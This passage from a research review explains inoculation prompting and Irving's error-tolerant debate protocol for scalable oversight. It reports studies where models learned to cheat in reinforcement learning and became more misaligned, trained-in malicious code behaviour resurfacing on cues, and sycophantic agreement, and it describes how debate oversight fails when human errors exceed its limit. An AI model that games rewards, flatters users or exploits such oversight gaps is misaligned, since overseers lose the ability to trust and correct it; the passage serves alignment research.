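Small differences in wording matter, however. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Instructions that produced more of the flaw before training tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, the base model did not follow the instructions at all, so they could not be chosen by their effect before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the model refused harmful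 requests.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides some evidence from reinforcement learning. It describes an open-source training environment in which models learned to cheat and then became more misaligned on other tests. Inoculation prompting reduced this spread across four or five training runs per setting. Training the model on synthetic documents meant to implant a belief with the same protective effect did not reduce the spread, even though the model appeared to have learned the belief. Dubiński and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in its production training.

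The flaw can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that even prompts that meant the opposite of the instruction could trigger misaligned answers. Training on the model's own responses reduced this effect but did not remove it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The model behaved well by default, but prompts that mentioned writing code, even secure code, brought back some of the misalignment.

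*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant that uses an invented word to mark the training context. Measured misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, even though the prompt did not contain the invented word. On category S, the equivalent risk is that a model trained to agree when told the user is right would also agree when a user insists on being right. None of these experiments tests the method on preference labels from people who are honestly mistaken.

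### Debate when the wrong answers are unknown

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems on questions they can't judge directly. Two AI systems argue about a claim, breaking it into smaller questions until they reach ones that a person can answer. In theory, a very long procedure that asked people every small question would give a safe final answer, and debate reaches the same answer while asking only a few of those questions. But if people are consistently wrong about some of the small questions, the long procedure can give an unsafe answer, and debate will reproduce it.

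*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a form of debate that tolerates a limited share of consistent human errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, under some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it.

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions for rejection. The marked questions can make up at most a share ε of the distribution.
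2. Alice and Bob debate the claim, breaking it into smaller questions.
3. When the debate reaches a question for a person, the person's answer counts if the question is unmarked. If it is marked, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes.
4. Alice wins if her argument still succeeds with Bob's replacements.

Bob could defeat an argument that depends on human errors by marking exactly the questions that people get wrong and replacing their answers with correct ones. He can also use this power dishonestly, so Alice needs an argument that survives any set of replacements within the limit. Irving states that if both debaters have unlimited abilities, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

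Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace 100 answers. He can defeat any argument that depends on a single human answer. But if 301 separate answers support Alice's claim and she needs only a majority of them, Bob still loses by 201 to 100 after reversing 100 of them.

On category S, ε would have to be about 10% for Bob to reject every question about which people hold a false belief. Alice could then no longer rely on asking people whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. She could still argue from the width of the wall, the distance to the Moon and the sharpness of human eyesight, unless Bob could reject those questions too. The method therefore works better for claims that people can support in several ways, and it will fail to establish some true claims that they can support in only one way.

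### Which distribution the limit applies to

A kind of question that is rare in ordinary use can be common in debates. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters end up asking them, which may be very strange. For example, a strange kind of question that people usually get wrong might make up 1% of ordinary questions but 90% of the questions in debates.

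If the limit applies to ordinary questions and ε is 1%, Bob can replace the answers to all the strange questions, and Alice can rarely win. If the limit applies to the questions asked in debates, Bob can replace only 1% of those answers, while people may be wrong on most of them. The assumption behind the method is then false, and Alice can win with a false claim. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but this doesn't show how often people answer them correctly.

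In practice, Bob also can't write down his rule, because it covers every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking Cliff, one question at a time, whether to reject it. Resetting Cliff after each question keeps his decisions consistent, and testing him on sampled questions shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out in advance which human answers might matter, and this could be very hard. Irving considers building up the rule during the debate instead, but doesn't know how to do this when different branches ask overlapping questions. It is also unclear what the method guarantees for debaters with limited abilities.

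The computer scientist Wei Dai objected in a comment on Irving's post that nobody can measure ε on questions without known answers, which are the ones where debate is most needed. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers from larger teams with more expertise and time, and compare ordinary answers against them. This gives some information about ε if the distribution of questions is known, though Irving concedes that knowing it is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until debates stop producing useful work and then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing", because it sets ε by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

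Dai's other objection is that few important claims may have arguments that survive Bob's replacements. Suppose the human is replaced by an oracle that correctly says whether any computer program will eventually stop, and Alice makes a claim about one program. The programs relevant to her claim are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can reject every useful answer and stay within the limit. Dai was unsure how well this analogy applies to human questions, and Irving's reply did not address it. The analogy suggests that the method works best when many parts of the distribution support a claim, and badly when all the relevant questions belong to one small category, as they might in a specialised field.

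Irving's post presents a theoretical protocol and reports no experiments. A year later, in the paper on automated alignment research, Bowkis, Irving and colleagues warned that debate may not work for tasks without clear criteria because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. In the example with 301 answers, Alice wins because Bob can reverse only 100 of them. If all 301 depend on one false assumption that people share, human error already exceeds the limit, and the protocol gives no protection.
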